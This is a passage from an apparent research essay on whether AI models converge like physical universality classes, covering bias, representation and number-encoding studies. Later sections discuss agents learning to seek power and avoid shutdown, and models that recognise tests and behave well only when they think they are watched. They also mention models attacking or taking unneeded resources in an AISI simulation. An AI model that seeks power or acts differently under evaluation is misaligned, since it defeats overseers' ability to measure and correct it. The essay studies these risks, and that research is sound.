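Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a crossed experiment. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instructions, with three seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases. One was the tendency to overvalue guaranteed outcomes, which produces the Allais choices. Most versions of T5 showed this tendency and most versions of OLMo showed the opposite, whichever instructions they were trained on. Over all 32 biases, grouping the models by pretrained parent scored 0.10 and grouping them by instructions scored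 0.03, on a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups. This supports common origin for one kind of incoherence, though 0.10 is a weak grouping. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and data, so the experiment can't show which of the two is responsible.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, separated those two factors for a different measure, how a model's loss on one collection of text relates to its loss on other texts and tests. Across more than 6,000 saved models, changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially, while replacing a transformer with Mamba barely changed it. They didn't have every combination, so they varied one factor at a time and matched the others. Data also seem to affect how networks represent their inputs. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) cites earlier work that identifies overlapping data and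 similar tasks as the main causes of similarity between representations.

Whether architectures appear alike can depend on the measure, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* when they studied how language models represent numbers. The models represent the numbers from 0 to 999 with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These patterns appeared in every architecture, but also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so they may not indicate a universality class. A stricter test was whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from the representation. It could for a transformer and one newer recurrent network, but did no better than chance for an LSTM, an older recurrent design. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the text with random ones of the same overall frequency, the classifier also failed for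 the transformer, though the repeating patterns remained.

Similarity between trained models is not evidence of convergence if it was already present in the raw data or before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had more similar representations than trained ones (0.86 versus 0.61, where 1 means identical). Any experiment therefore needs to compare trained models with both the raw data and untrained models.

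### Less closely related systems

Mamba and RWKV are useful because they aren't transformers. Diffusion language models are also useful because they don't have to write from left to right. They start with a text whose words are all hidden and fill them in over several passes. But developers usually train all these models on human text, so they still share an origin despite their different architectures.

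Agents that learn entirely by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds would be more valuable evidence. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It is far too narrow to count as capable here, and a broad agent would need a simulated world with many kinds of tasks. People would still design that world and its rewards. If every designer built a world where resources are useful and shutdown loses the agent reward, the agents could learn to seek power because of those shared choices.

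### Why the results could still mislead

Models can appear to converge because they recognize tests. Suppose two models would take unneeded vans in 50% and 10% of real runs but always behave well when they recognize a test. Weak versions never recognize one, so the measured gap is 40 points. If stronger versions recognize 90% of tests, the measured rates are 5% and 1%, and the gap is 4 points. The difference seems to shrink with capability, as it would in a universality class, but the models' behavior in real use has not changed. Some models in AISI's simulation seemed to recognize the test, so this is a practical problem. Researchers could set aside runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test, but a model may suspect one without writing it down, so records of ordinary use would be a better check.

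A narrow range of capability also makes it hard to detect whether a gap between models is shrinking. Suppose a gap of 10 points shrinks in proportion to training computation raised to the power −0.3. If the largest model uses four times as much computation as the smallest, the gap falls to 6.6 points. With 100 runs per model and rates near 25%, chance alone moves the measured gap by about 6 points, which is too much to detect the change. A thousandfold range would reduce the gap to 1.3 points, but measuring so small a gap would take many more runs.

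Matching rates may also fit more than one class. Two of the models in AISI's simulation never attacked, but mostly for different reasons. Similarly, the exponent measured for MnPSe3 lay near the values for two classes of magnet. Physicists resolve such cases by measuring several exponents and checking the relations between them. AI researchers could similarly measure how power-seeking changes with the size of the gain, the chance of getting caught and the length of the task. Models in the same class should give matching curves for all three, apart from differences of scale.

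### Animals, people and firms

Animals provide some cases that human text didn't influence. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago, and complex brains evolved separately in the two lineages. But natural selection directly favors survival, so an animal that avoids death doesn't show that agents with arbitrary goals would avoid shutdown. Animals are better evidence about concepts and skills, though shared ancestry matters there too. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins depend on a spine that evolved only once.

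Billions of people count as fewer than billions of independent cases, because they belong to one species and learn from each other. People and language models are not independent cases either, because people wrote the text that the models learn from. If a model bargains or tries to keep its position as people do, it may be imitating them. People are still useful evidence of how much upbringing and institutions can change the pursuit of power in minds of almost the same design.

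Firms are structured very differently from brains, and their stated goals vary more than those of animals. But people run them, and firms copy each other and obey similar laws. It would be most useful to compare firms with different objectives. Builders sometimes set up a company for one project and close it when the work is finished, while a company with no end date may keep expanding for decades. If such differences persist among equally competent firms, they suggest that the objective is one of the details that matter, at least in organizations of people.
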